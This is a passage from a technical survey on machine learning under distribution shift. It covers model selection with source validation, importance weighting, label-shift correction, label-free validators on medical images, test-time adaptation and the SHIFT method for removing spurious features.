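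The coloured digits show how both findings can be right. Suppose colour agrees with the label 60% of the time in a new domain, and networks have learned the colour rule to different degrees. A network that applies the rule to a share $k$ of images and guesses on the rest scores $50+35k$ per cent on the training domains and $50+10k$ per cent on the new one. These points lie on a rising line, so the best network on the training domains, at 85%, is also the best on the new one, at 60%. The shape rule scores 75% on both, which puts it far above the line. A study that contained only colour networks would find that training-domain accuracy reliably predicts accuracy on the new domain, but choosing a model that way would miss the shape rule, which scores 15 points higher there.

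In the original reversed domain, the line slopes downwards for models that mix the two rules. A model that follows colour on a share $c$ of images and shape on the rest scores $75+10c$ in training and $75-65c$ in deployment, so each point gained on validation comes with a 6.5-point drop in deployment.

Later studies measure the relation case by case. *Vision Transformer Neural Architecture Search for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2025) computes rank correlations for 3,000 network designs, separately for each kind of image shift. *Data Curation Matters* (2025) trains models on tabular data with many settings and checks how well a straight line fits their results before using the line to make predictions. Both checks need labelled data from the shifted domain, so they can justify the method only for types of shift already seen.

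The score used to choose a checkpoint also matters. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) tracks a model's perplexity during training, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct answers. On familiar data, accuracy rose as perplexity fell, with a correlation of −0.94. On unfamiliar data, the most accurate checkpoint had one of the worst perplexities, because the model had become more confident in its wrong answers as well as its right ones. Stopping training when perplexity is lowest may therefore miss the most accurate checkpoint.

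### What tuning achieves as the shift grows

In *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (October 2026), Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis directly measure how far the benefits of tuning extend. They tuned every method on source data alone, as a practitioner would have to. For quantities such as concrete strength or remaining engine life, the models predict a range that should contain the true value 95% of the time. The score is the width of the range plus a heavy penalty for missing the true value, so a model cannot do well by giving very wide or very narrow ranges.

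Lawal and colleagues tested on three levels of shift. Without shift, training and test data come from a random split. Under soft shift, the test data are concentrated at one end of a variable such as temperature but still overlap with the training data. Under hard shift, the test cases have little or no counterpart in training, for example concrete older than any training sample or an engine with a new type of fault. They compared tuned settings with the defaults for each of 280 combinations of method, dataset and random seed.

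| Shift | Rank correlation between gain on validation and gain on test | Tuned settings beat defaults |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33 | 59% |
| Soft | 0.40 | 58% |
| Hard | 0.04 | 49% |

Validation gains predicted test gains only moderately well, even without shift. Under hard shift there was no relation between the two, but tuning still had large effects in individual cases. For one method, the settings chosen on source data lowered the share of true values inside the predicted range from 100% to 54% on ship turbines and raised it from 25% to 72% on the heating needs of buildings.

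Settings can control how a model behaves beyond the range of its training data, and validation within that range cannot measure this behavior. Tree-based models, for example, give a constant prediction beyond the last value at which they split. Two such models were trained on buildings with up to 25% glazing and learned an average heating load of 22.8 kWh/m². They predicted the same average at 40% glazing, where the true average was 25.4 kWh/m².

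The benchmark covers seven datasets, small models and numerical predictions, so its correlations may not carry over to image classifiers. Still, the pattern fits the earlier evidence that validation on source data helps when the new domain overlaps with the old ones but is unreliable otherwise. *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer* (2026) tests whether a selection rule can do better by using the differences among the source domains. Neither its original rule nor a reweighted version consistently outperformed pooling on a collection of product reviews and on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

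Lawal and colleagues recommend splitting the data along the variable that will change in deployment, such as age or calendar time, and reporting several configurations when the model will have to extrapolate. They also recommend keeping all records from one machine on the same side of the split. When they split engine records at random, so that the same engine appeared on both sides, one method's ranges contained the true value for 90% of records from new engines instead of 96%. Importance-weighted cross-validation and comparing how far models agree can improve on source validation, but both need unlabelled deployment inputs, which the next section covers.

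### Choosing how cautious to be

When several training domains are available, a practitioner also has to decide how much the hardest ones should count. Average loss ignores the spread between domains, while worst-case loss depends on a single domain. Eastwood and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a setting between these extremes. They treat domains as random draws and look for a model whose loss will be low in most of them. With $R_e(f)$ for the loss of model $f$ in domain $e$, the objective is

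$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t\quad\text{subject to}\quad \Pr_e\big(R_e(f)\le t\big)\ge\alpha.$$

At $\alpha=0.9$, the model's loss is below $t$ in at least 90% of domains, and training minimizes $t$. Here $\alpha$ is a share of domains, and a higher value means more caution.

In a made-up example with ten hospitals, model A has an error rate of 5% at nine of them and 40% at the tenth, and model B has 10% at all ten. At $\alpha=0.9$, model A is better because its $t$ is 5%, compared with 10% for model B. At $\alpha=0.95$, the tenth hospital counts, so model B is better. The quantile does not depend on how bad the remaining cases are, so at $\alpha=0.9$ model A would still be better if its error rate at the tenth hospital were 90%.

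Few collections contain enough domains to estimate a high quantile. With three training hospitals, the chance that at least one belongs to the hardest tenth of all hospitals is $1-0.9^3$, or 27%. Raising this chance to 95% takes 29 hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues therefore fit the observed losses with a smooth curve that extends beyond the worst of them.

The fitted curve can favour stable rules. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20% in the two training domains, with a mean of 15% and a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The shape rule has an error rate of 25% in both. If the curve is normal, the colour rule's quantile passes 25% at $\alpha\approx0.92$, and any higher value selects the shape rule. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the method recovers a predictor based only on the causes of the label as $\alpha$ approaches one. But the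 curve does not predict the colour rule's 90% error rate when the colours are reversed, which is more than ten standard deviations above the mean. The method selects shape because the colour rule's error rate varies between the training domains. This helps only if the features that vary a little in training are the ones that fail later.

The developer also has to fix $\alpha$ before training, although the right degree of caution may depend on who uses the model. A clinic where a doctor checks every result can accept more risk than one where nobody does. In *Domain Generalisation via Imprecise Learning*, Singh and colleagues (2024) let the user set the level of caution at deployment, without retraining. They give the network this level as an extra input and train it for the whole range of levels at once.

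They express caution through CVaR, applied to domains instead of examples. The loss averages over the hardest domains, and the CVaR level sets what fraction of all domains these make up. For the ten hospitals, averaging over the worst fraction $k$ gives model A an error of $5+3.5/k$ per cent when $k$ is at least 0.1. Model A is therefore better than model B when $k$ is above 0.7, and worse below that. A user who cares about the average over all hospitals would get predictions like model A's, and one who cares about the worst half would get predictions like model B's.

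This flexibility is limited to the training domains. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule's CVaR is between 15% and 20% at every level of caution, while the shape rule's is always 25%, so changing the level of caution would never lead the user to select the shape rule.

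## Using unlabelled inputs from deployment

The methods for unseen domains use no data from the new domain, but inputs often arrive before labels. A hospital with a new scanner has thousands of scans within weeks, while confirmed diagnoses may take months. As the flu example showed, a practitioner cannot tell from unlabelled inputs which kind of shift produced them. A practitioner who is willing to assume one kind can still use the inputs to compute weights, correct predictions or compare models.

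### Density ratios from a classifier

The covariate-shift weight $w(x)=p_{\text{test}}(x)/p_{\text{train}}(x)$ is a ratio of two densities that are very hard to estimate for images, but the ratio itself is easier to get. You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, use an existing trick. They pool $n_s$ training inputs with $n_t$ deployment inputs, train a classifier to predict where each input came from, and convert its probabilities into weights with Bayes' rule:

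$$w(x)=\frac{n_s}{n_t}\cdot\frac{P(\text{deployment}\mid x)}{P(\text{training}\mid x)}.$$

With 4,000 training inputs and 1,000 deployment inputs, an input that the classifier gives a 20% chance of coming from deployment has weight 1, and one with a 50% chance has weight 4. Training this classifier and computing the weights don't require class labels.

The weights have two uses. Shimodaira put them in the training loss in 2000. In 2007 Sugiyama and colleagues put them in the validation score instead, a method known as importance-weighted cross-validation. Each candidate model $g$ trains on part of the labelled data, and its score on the $m$ held-out examples is

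$$\hat R(g)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}w(x_i)\,\ell(g(x_i),y_i).$$

If the weights are correct, the weighted validation loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment, by the importance-weighting identity. Validation weights also still have an effect when the network is large. A large network can cancel the effect of training weights by fitting every training example, but it is not trained on the validation examples.

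An unbiased estimate can still be useless if its variance is too high. *Robust Covariate Shift Prediction with General Losses and Feature Views* (Liu and Ziebart, 2017) cites a 2010 result by Cortes and colleagues showing that guarantees for weighted training need a finite second moment, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}[w(x)^2]<\infty$. This quantity can grow quickly. For a single normally distributed input with standard deviation 1 in both training and deployment, a shift of $\delta$ in the mean gives $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{\delta^2}$. The last column uses the effective sample size from earlier, $n/\mathbb{E}[w^2]$.

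| Shift in the mean | $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ | Effective sample size of 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 7,788 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 3,679 |
| 2 | 55 | 183 |
| 3 | 8,103 | 1 |

When inputs are independent, their contributions to $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ multiply. Forty inputs that each shift by half a standard deviation give $\mathbb{E}[w^2]=e^{10}$, or about 22,000, although none has changed much. The second moment can also be infinite even when every value is possible in both training and deployment. In the one-input example, it is infinite if the deployment standard deviation is at least $\sqrt2$ times the training one, because the weights grow too fast in the tails.

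The average weight can indicate that training does not cover all of deployment. Correct weights average 1 over the training distribution when coverage is complete, and 0.7 when training covers only 70% of deployment. With raw images, training often covers none of deployment. Two scanners leave different traces in their images, so a good classifier can separate the images perfectly, and every training image then gets a weight close to zero.

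You and colleagues reduce both problems by computing the ratio on a network's features instead of its inputs. They work with domain adaptation, which trains a network on labelled source data and unlabelled target data together and usually brings the features of the two domains closer, so that the weights become less extreme. Their method, Deep Embedded Validation, also uses the fact that correct weights average one. If the weights in a particular validation sample average 1.1, the loss estimate is probably off in a predictable direction, and the method corrects it:

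$$\hat R-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w\ell,w)}{\mathrm{Var}(w)}\,(\bar w-1).$$

This multiplies the variance by $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between $w\ell$ and $w$. A correlation of 0.9 removes 81% of it.

You et al. describe the estimate as unbiased, but that requires covariate shift to hold for the features as well as for the images. The Waterbirds example showed that it does not hold for features that record only the background, so the estimate is wrong for models with such features, which are the most important ones to detect.

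Weill and Wang (2026), in *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs*, select a model without using the density ratio. They split the labelled data, train candidate models with different regularisation penalties on one half, and train a separate labelling model on the other. The labelling model assigns a probability to each deployment input, and they choose the candidate that best fits these probabilities. The labelling model should have a weaker penalty than the one that would be best for source accuracy, because bias in its labels distorts the ranking of candidates more than noise does. Their guarantees cover kernel versions of linear, logistic and Poisson regression, but still assume covariate shift and full coverage.

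The source labels may also be incomplete, as when a hospital knows the outcome only for patients whom a doctor sent for further tests. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Ulichney and Coston (2026) show that each labelled patient then needs the weight $w(x)/\pi(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ is the chance that a patient with record $x$ was tested. If a kind of patient is twice as common at the new hospital, and the old hospital tested a quarter of them, each tested patient of that kind gets a weight of 8. Their full estimator adds a model of the expected loss to reduce errors from poorly estimated weights. On intensive-care records, it tracked the true loss more closely than methods that correct only the shift or only the missing labels. They note that the covariate-shift assumption cannot be tested directly from such data.

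### Less certainty where training data are thin

Weighting pushes a model to extrapolate from the few training examples that resemble deployment. Robust covariate-shift prediction, which Liu and Ziebart introduced in 2014, lowers the model's confidence there instead. It treats prediction as a game in which an opponent chooses the worst possible labels for the deployment inputs, subject to matching certain averages measured on the training data. For logarithmic loss, the best reply is

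$$\hat P(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\exp\!\Big[\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)}\,\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\Big],$$

where $\phi$ lists the features whose averages must match, $\theta$ holds the fitted coefficients and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. The density ratio is now upside down. If two classes differ by 3 in the score $\theta\cdot\phi$, the model gives the likelier class a probability of 95% where both densities are equal, 57% where the input is ten times as common in deployment, and 50% where training has no such inputs at all.

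When the coefficients are fixed, the ratio changes the confidence but not which label ranks first. The benefit is therefore greatest when someone acts on the confidence, for example by sending uncertain scans to a radiologist.

With many input dimensions, most deployment inputs have a tiny ratio, and the model predicts 50% almost everywhere. One remedy is to use more features to restrict the opponent. In a two-dimensional illustration in *Kernel Robust Bias-Aware Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Liu, Fathony and Ziebart, 2017), adding second- and third-order features to linear ones lowered the deployment loss from 0.74 to 0.53, where a coin toss scores 1. Another remedy is to assume that some features carry over beyond the region where training data are plentiful. Liu and Ziebart's 2017 version has a setting for how far they carry over, which ranges between the cautious method and importance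 weighting. In their example, an intermediate setting gave the lowest loss.

Segovia-Martín, Mazuelas and Liu (2023), in *Double-Weighting for Covariate Shift Adaptation*, combine the two approaches by weighting training inputs by $\beta$ and deployment inputs by $\alpha$:

$$\beta(x)=\min\!\Big(\frac{p_{\text{test}}(x)}{p_{\text{train}}(x)},\,C\Big),\qquad \alpha(x)=\min\!\Big(C\,\frac{p_{\text{train}}(x)}{p_{\text{test}}(x)},\,1\Big).$$

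With $C=4$, an input that is 20 times as common in deployment as in training gets a training weight of 4 instead of 20, and the model's scores on it shrink to a fifth. Because $\alpha\,p_{\text{test}}$ equals $\beta\,p_{\text{train}}$ for every input, training averages weighted by $\beta$ estimate deployment averages weighted by $\alpha$, even when neither distribution covers the other. Inputs that never occur in training have $\alpha=0$, so the model gives the labels equal probability. The cap keeps $\mathbb{E}[\beta^2]$ at or below $C$, however large the shift. An older method, flattening, raises the ratio $p_{\text{test}}/p_{\text{train}}$ to a power below one. This also reduces extreme weights, but it introduces bias and does not change the model's confidence on unfamiliar inputs.

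### Correcting the class mix

Label shift leaves the model's error rates within each class unchanged. Take a test that flags 90% of patients with a disease and 20% of those without. If a share $\pi$ of the new patients have the disease, the share that the model flags is

$$q=0.9\,\pi+0.2\,(1-\pi).$$

If the model flags 34% of the new patients, then $\pi = (0.34-0.2)/(0.9-0.2) = 0.2$, so 20% have the disease. With several classes, the two rates become a matrix of how often the model predicts each class for each true label, and solving for $\pi$ means inverting that matrix.

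The estimate can then correct individual predictions. If the model gives a patient a 70% chance of having the disease, the patient's odds are 2.33. If half of the training patients had the disease and the estimate for deployment is 20%, the corrected odds are $2.33\times0.2/0.8=0.58$, which is a 37% chance.

Dividing by the gap between the two rates magnifies sampling error. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points for $q$ and 2.1 for $\pi$. If the model flagged 30% of sick patients and 20% of healthy ones, the standard error of $\pi$ would be about ten times that of $q$.

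Using data from more patients reduces this error, but does not help if the assumption is wrong. Suppose 35% of patients have the disease, but a new scanner makes it harder to see, so the model flags only 60% of those who have it. The model then flags $0.6\times0.35+0.2\times0.65=0.34$ of all patients, the same fraction as before.

| Per 1,000 patients | Detection unchanged, 20% have the disease | Detection worse, 35% have the disease |
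|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 340 | 340 |
| Flagged and ill | 180 | 210 |
| Ill but missed | 20 | 140 |
| Correct predictions | 820 | 730 |

If 35% of the training patients were also ill, the class mix has not changed, but the correction estimates that the disease has become much rarer and makes the model even less likely to flag anyone.

Examining the scans themselves instead of the predictions may not help. Suppose 150 of the 350 ill patients now have scans that look just like those of healthy people, while the other 200 look as ill patients always did. The hospital then has 200 typical "ill" scans and 800 typical "healthy" ones, the same collection that label shift to 20% would produce. No method can distinguish the two cases using any number of unlabelled scans. In other cases, the problem is detectable from the scans. Under label shift, the model's scores must follow a mixture of the two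 score distributions seen in training, so a poor fit rules out label shift, although a good fit doesn't confirm it.

### Experts for different class mixes

A practitioner can also prepare for several class mixes during training and pick among them later. Zhang, Hooi and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Aggregation of Diverse Experts for Test-Agnostic Long-Tailed Recognition*, do this for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many examples and most have few. Their method, SADE, trains three classifiers, or experts, on top of shared layers:

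- The forward expert trains with the ordinary loss, so it favours the common classes.
- The uniform expert has $\log\pi_k$ added to its score for class $k$ during training, where $\pi_k$ is that class's share of the training data. The added term accounts for how common the class is, so the expert need not learn this, and without the term its predictions suit equally common classes.
- The backward expert has $\log\pi_k-\lambda\log\bar\pi_k$ added, where $\bar\pi$ lists the same shares in reverse order. It favours the rare classes.

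In deployment, SADE makes two randomly altered copies of each unlabelled image, for example by cropping or recolouring it. It then adjusts three weights, one for each expert, to make the combined predictions for the two copies as similar as possible. This works because each expert's predictions are more stable on the classes it handles well. On ImageNet-LT, a long-tailed version of ImageNet, the similarity between the forward expert's predictions for the two copies was 0.60 on common classes and 0.43 on rare ones. For the backward expert, it was 0.52 and 0.58.

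Zhang and colleagues tested several ways of using the unlabelled images with the same three experts. In the first and last columns below, the most common class in the test set has 50 times as many images as the rarest. LADE is an earlier method that requires the true class proportions of the test set.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-LT, 2021 | Same order as training | All classes equal | Reversed order |
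|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 66.1% | 48.0% | 27.6% |
| LADE, given the true class mix | 65.8% | 52.3% | 49.2% |
| Three experts, equal weights | 65.5% | 58.8% | 49.8% |
| Three experts, label-shift correction | 69.1% | 53.3% | 36.8% |
| Three experts, entropy minimisation | 68.0% | 58.6% | 45.7% |
| Three experts, learned weights (SADE) | 69.4% | 58.8% | 53.1% |

The learned weights favoured the expert suited to the test distribution. The forward, uniform and backward experts got weights of 0.52, 0.35 and 0.13 when the test resembled training, and 0.17, 0.27 and 0.56 when the class order was reversed. When the test contained only rare classes, learning the weights raised accuracy from 42.5% to 53.6%. Still, most of the improvement over an ordinary network came from having the experts. In the reversed test, equal weights added 22.2 points and learning the weights added another 3.3.

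The label-shift correction did badly even though these tests meet its assumption that only the class mix changes. Its table of error rates was probably too noisy, since some classes have fewer than 20 training images. SADE estimates two free parameters in total, rather than one per class, which limits how far off its estimate can be. This also limits the class mixes it can represent, so a deployment where the classes change in some unrelated pattern may not fit any of the experts.

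### How far label-free selection falls short

Many scores are meant to rank models using unlabelled deployment data, but the largest recent test is discouraging. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment?*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) applied ten domain-adaptation algorithms to eleven transfers between medical image collections. The tasks were to detect Alzheimer's disease on brain scans, pneumonia on chest X-rays and glaucoma on two kinds of eye image. They ran each algorithm at three adaptation strengths and saved 50 versions of the network per run. They then used 13 label-free scores, which they call validators, to choose among more than 80,000 trained models.

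The table gives balanced accuracy on the new collection for four of the transfers, and the average over all eleven. The first results column is for the model chosen by the validator that did best on that transfer. The ensemble averages the predictions of the models chosen by all the validators, and the next two columns use a few labelled images from the new collection.

| Transfer | Best validator | Ensemble | Smallest label budget | Largest label budget | Best model |
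|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scans, ADNI-1 to ADNI-2 | 85.7% | 89.0% | 78.6% | 87.5% | 93.2% |
| Chest X-rays, RSNA to children | 79.1% | 80.0% | 76.5% | 85.0% | 89.7% |
| Chest X-rays, CRD to LDD | 74.9% | 55.1% | 77.1% | 80.5% | 82.9% |
| Eye images, OCT to SLO | 62.7% | 66.3% | 60.0% | 64.4% | 67.4% |
| Average of eleven | 78.2% | 78.0% | 74.8% | 79.5% | 84.5% |

Even when the best validator was used for each transfer, the model it picked fell short of the best model by 6.4 points on average and by up to 10.6. The shortfall in practice is larger, because a different validator did best on each transfer and identifying it requires target labels. Some choices were worse than not adapting. For example, on the first transfer, the InfoMax validator picked a model with 84.2% accuracy from the networks without adaptation and one with 76.2% from those trained with the MCC algorithm.

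Part of the gap may be luck. The "best model" is the highest scorer among more than a thousand candidates on the same images used to measure its accuracy, and the brain-scan sets have only about 100 images each. Its score therefore overstates its true accuracy, as it would after tuning on a small validation set. Luck is a poor explanation for the 10.6-point gap on children's X-rays, because that set has several thousand images and the gap ranged from 6.1 to 10.6 points across four network designs.

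Source-guided validators start from labelled source data. They include plain source accuracy, importance-weighted validation and Deep Embedded Validation. Other validators use only the model's predictions for the new images. An entropy score ranks models higher when their predictions are confident. InfoMax also ranks them higher when the predictions are spread over the classes, because a model that labels every scan healthy can be perfectly confident. Embedding-based validators use the network's features, for example to check whether neighbouring images get similar predictions or whether clusters match the predicted classes. They rely on the classes forming clusters, but the clusters may instead reflect the scanner or the background.

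No type of validator was reliable. On the transfer from OCT to SLO eye images, one validator's scores had a rank correlation with true accuracy of 0.88 for models from one algorithm and −0.42 for models from another. Practitioners must also choose between algorithms, which was harder still. On the first brain-scan transfer, source accuracy had a correlation of 0.57 with target accuracy among the models of one algorithm, but −0.04 when Xiong and colleagues pooled the top ten models of every algorithm.

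Two other common scores, which this study did not include, are confidence thresholds and agreement between models. For the first, a practitioner finds the threshold at which the share of labelled source inputs with higher confidence equals the model's accuracy on those inputs. The share of deployment inputs above the same threshold then estimates the model's accuracy in deployment. This requires confidence to relate to accuracy in the same way on source and deployment inputs. The second score uses the fact that when two models give different labels, at least one of them is wrong. If they disagree on a share $d$ of inputs, their error rates therefore add up to at least $d$. Agreement does not guarantee that either model is right, because both can make the same mistakes.

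The coloured digits show how both scores can fail. Half the images are red in both training and deployment, so a network that relies only on colour gives the same mix of predictions, with the same confidence, in both. Any threshold gives an accuracy estimate of about 85%, but the network's actual accuracy in deployment is 10%. Two such networks also agree on every image. A colour network and a shape network would agree on 67.5% of training images and 30% of deployment images. This drop reveals a change, but it doesn't show which network has failed.

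Larrea, Mansilla and Ferrante (2026) report more encouraging results for an easier choice. In *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift*, they rank six pretrained models by how well each would detect pneumonia on X-rays from a new hospital. For each model, they sort the new images into bins by the model's predicted probability. They then train two small classifiers per bin, one with the images labelled healthy and the other with them labelled pneumonia, adding real examples of the opposite class from the source data. If a bin contains only one class, one classifier does much better than the other on held-out source images. Models with purer bins get higher scores.

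With a small classifier trained on top of each model, the label-free score had a rank correlation of 0.943 with true accuracy for all three source collections. With six models, this means one neighbouring pair was in the wrong order each time. Ranking by source accuracy gave 1.000, 0.829 and 0.943. The label-free score was more useful when labels were scarce. With 100 held-out source images from one collection, its average correlation was 0.911, compared with 0.749 for source accuracy.

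These results cover one disease and one new hospital. Larrea and colleagues also adjusted the new images to have the same share of pneumonia as the source, which removes label shift but requires labels. Six different pretrained models are probably easier to rank than a thousand versions of similar networks. Label-free scores may therefore be good enough to discard a clearly unsuitable model but not to choose a model's training settings.

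### Adapting the model during deployment

Test-time adaptation uses incoming inputs to update the model. A popular method, Tent, adjusts the network's batch-normalisation layers to lower the entropy of its predictions, making them more confident. In self-training, a closely related method, the model repeatedly labels the new inputs and trains on those labels.

*Self-training Avoids Using Spurious Features Under Domain Shift* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2020) proves that self-training on unlabelled deployment inputs can stop a model from using a spurious feature. The model is linear, with score $w_1\cdot x_1+w_2\cdot x_2$. The intended features $x_1$ determine the label, and the spurious features $x_2$ are unrelated to it in deployment. Training minimises the average of $e^{-|\text{score}|}$, which is small when predictions are confident.

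A simplified calculation shows why the result depends on the starting point. Suppose the intended features contribute $+3$ or $-3$ to the score, and the spurious feature adds normal noise with standard deviation $s$. The loss is 0.050 without noise and 0.081 with $s=1$, because noise moves some scores towards zero. Lowering the loss therefore reduces the use of the spurious feature. If the model ignores the intended features, they contribute zero, and the loss is 0.52 with $s=1$ and 0.34 with $s=2$. Lowering the loss then makes the model rely even more on the spurious feature.

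The theorem therefore requires a reasonably accurate initial model with limited reliance on the spurious features, and classes that are well separated in the intended ones. Accuracy alone is not enough, because Chen and colleagues describe a case where the model predicts most inputs correctly and very confidently, so those inputs contribute almost nothing to the gradient. The few uncertain inputs then determine the direction of training and can increase the use of the spurious feature. Adapting a network this way is therefore riskiest when it needs adaptation because it relies on the background.

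In the 2021 comparison above, Tent raised accuracy by 2.5 points when the test resembled training and lowered it by 4.1 points when the class order was reversed. Self-training lowered it by 7.4 points in the reversed test. Both methods strengthen the model's existing bias toward certain classes, and in the reversed test those were the wrong classes.

Whether adaptation helps also depends on settings such as the learning rate, which layers to change, the number of steps and when to reset the model. Even SADE, which adjusts only three weights, requires a choice of how many passes to make over the test images (five) and of $\lambda$ (2 on two datasets and 1 on the other two). Choosing these settings without labels is another case of label-free selection. The quantity that the method minimises is a poor guide. For example, a model that assigns every input to one class with full confidence has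 the lowest possible entropy. Xiong and colleagues' candidates likewise differed in algorithm, adaptation strength and length of training, although their algorithms adapt before deployment. A cautious user can keep the unadapted model as a candidate, but still needs evidence to choose between it and the adapted one.

### Labelling a few deployment examples

A few labels can provide that evidence. In the scanner example, unlabelled scans could not show which of the two explanations for the 34% of patients flagged was correct, however many were collected. But among the patients the model did not flag, 3% are ill under the first explanation and 21% under the second. If doctors examine 50 of these patients, they can expect to find one or two who are ill under the first explanation and ten or eleven under the second.

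Choosing the best of many models takes more labels than checking one assumption. Xiong and colleagues labelled between 5 and 25 brain scans, or between 1% and 5% of the images for the other tasks, and kept the model that did best on them. In the table above, selection with the fewest labels did worse on average than the best validator, and selection with the most labels did better by 1.3 points. But using the best validator requires already knowing which one to trust, while the labelling procedure is the same everywhere. Labelling also avoided the ensemble's sharp drop on the transfer from CRD to LDD, where averaging in poor models gave 55.1%. Even the smallest percentage can require many labels, since 1% of the largest X-ray collection is over 260 images.

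Unlabelled inputs can reduce the number of labels needed to choose between models. When only two models remain, inputs on which they agree do not affect the difference in their accuracy, so only the disagreements need labels. If the two models disagree on 15% of inputs in a two-class task and the first is right on 70% of those, it is 6 points more accurate overall. Forty labels from the disagreements estimate this difference with a standard error of 2.2 points, compared with 6.0 points for 40 labels from randomly chosen inputs. Random labelling would need about 310 labels to match the smaller error. Labels from disagreements alone don't show how accurate either model is, so deciding whether to deploy at all still requires labels from a random sample.

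Such labels could also be used for training. Lin, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSSL*, tested a version of this choice without distribution shift. The task was to pick one of many programs that language-model agents had written for learning from a few labelled and many unlabelled images. The researchers compared training on all the labels and picking the program with a label-free score against training on half the labels and picking with the other half. When they randomly chose which images to label for picking, the split changed final accuracy as follows.

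| Dataset | Change from using half the labels for selection |
|---|---|
| Eye disease | +26.1 points |
| Driving scenes | +10.0 points |
| Natural scenes | −0.8 points |
| Satellite images | −3.5 points |
| Textures | −4.7 points |
| Counting objects | −5.8 points |

The large gains came where the label-free score failed, and elsewhere the smaller training set lowered performance by a few points. Someone who cannot tell in advance whether the score will fail may reasonably accept that loss. More elaborate ways of choosing which images to label did not clearly beat random choice. A small labelled set can also be misleading if a search uses it too often. On the eye-disease data, when a small validation set guided both the agents' search and the final choice, the chosen program was up to 47 points less accurate than the best one the agents had found.

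## Training data that cannot separate two rules

A few labels from deployment can show which of two models is better, but labels from the training source cannot if the spurious feature predicts every one of them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, give a medical example. Many X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A network can learn to look for the drain and then miss untreated patients. If every patient in the collection with a collapsed lung had a drain and no other patient did, the labels would fit "find the collapsed lung" and "find the drain" equally well.

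### Why weights and validation cannot choose

Let $f$ be a rule that uses the intended feature and $g$ one that uses the spurious feature, and suppose they give the same output on every input that the training source can produce. Then $\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\ell(g(x_i),y_i)$ for every labelled example, and for any weights

$$\sum_i w_i\,\ell(f(x_i),y_i)=\sum_i w_i\,\ell(g(x_i),y_i).$$

The weights can depend on the group, the label or the loss, and can change at every step. Subsampling sets some of them to zero, while Group DRO and CVaR take the largest of many such sums, so both rules have the same loss under all of these methods. A validation set from the same source is just another list of such examples. Any score that depends only on predictions and labels, including worst-group accuracy, is therefore the same for both rules, and collecting more data from that source does not help. (If the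 rules give the same labels with different confidence, their losses can differ, but their accuracies cannot, and confidence is no evidence of which rule the designer wants.)

The argument weakens only slightly when the correlation is almost perfect. If the rules disagree on one input in 1,000, a validation set of 500 examples has a 39% chance of containing at least one such input.

Training still produces one particular network, but which one depends on influences unrelated to deployment, such as a bias towards simple rules or rules that need only small parameters. This is why Kirichenko and colleagues' network relied on the background when the background always matched the bird in training, even though the network could recognise the birds.

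Information about the intended rule therefore has to come from outside the labelled data. It can come from a person who knows which features should matter, or from new inputs on which the rules give different predictions.

### SHIFT

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use a person's judgement. Their method, SHIFT (Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming), removes parts of a trained network that a person considers irrelevant to the task. They tested it on short professional biographies, with profession as the intended feature and gender as the spurious one. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses. The method works as follows:

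1. Train the classifier. Marks and colleagues ran each biography through Pythia-70M, a small language model, and averaged the activations of its second-to-last layer over the words. They fitted a linear classifier to these averages and left the language model unchanged.
2. Split the activations into features with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, and many of these directions correspond to recognisable concepts.
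3. Estimate how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if each feature were set to zero, using gradients to avoid a separate run for each feature. Keep the features with the largest effects. There were 67.
4. Have a person inspect each one, looking at the passages of general text that activate it most and the words whose probability changes most without it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant. For example, they rejected a feature that responds to female-related words in biographies of women and makes words such as "husband" more likely, and kept one that responds to "nurse" and "RN".
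5. Set the rejected features to zero whenever the network runs.
6. Optionally, retrain the linear classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still removed.

Marks and colleagues measured accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male professors, male nurses, female professors and female nurses. "Gender accuracy" is the classifier's accuracy when its output is read as a guess at gender, so 50% is ideal. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their figures.

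| Method | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group | Groups seen in training | Unseen groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% | 99.3% | 24.5% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% | 93.4% | 73.2% |
| Neurons removed using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% | 98.7% | 52.3% |
| Features removed using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% | 92.8% | 84.2% |
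| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 92.5% | 84.5% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% | 95.1% | 91.1% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% | 92.4% | 93.6% |

The concept bottleneck represents each biography by its similarity to 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure", and classifies it from those similarities alone. The next two methods remove the 55 neurons or features that contribute most to predicting gender on the balanced set, so they use labels that SHIFT does not use.

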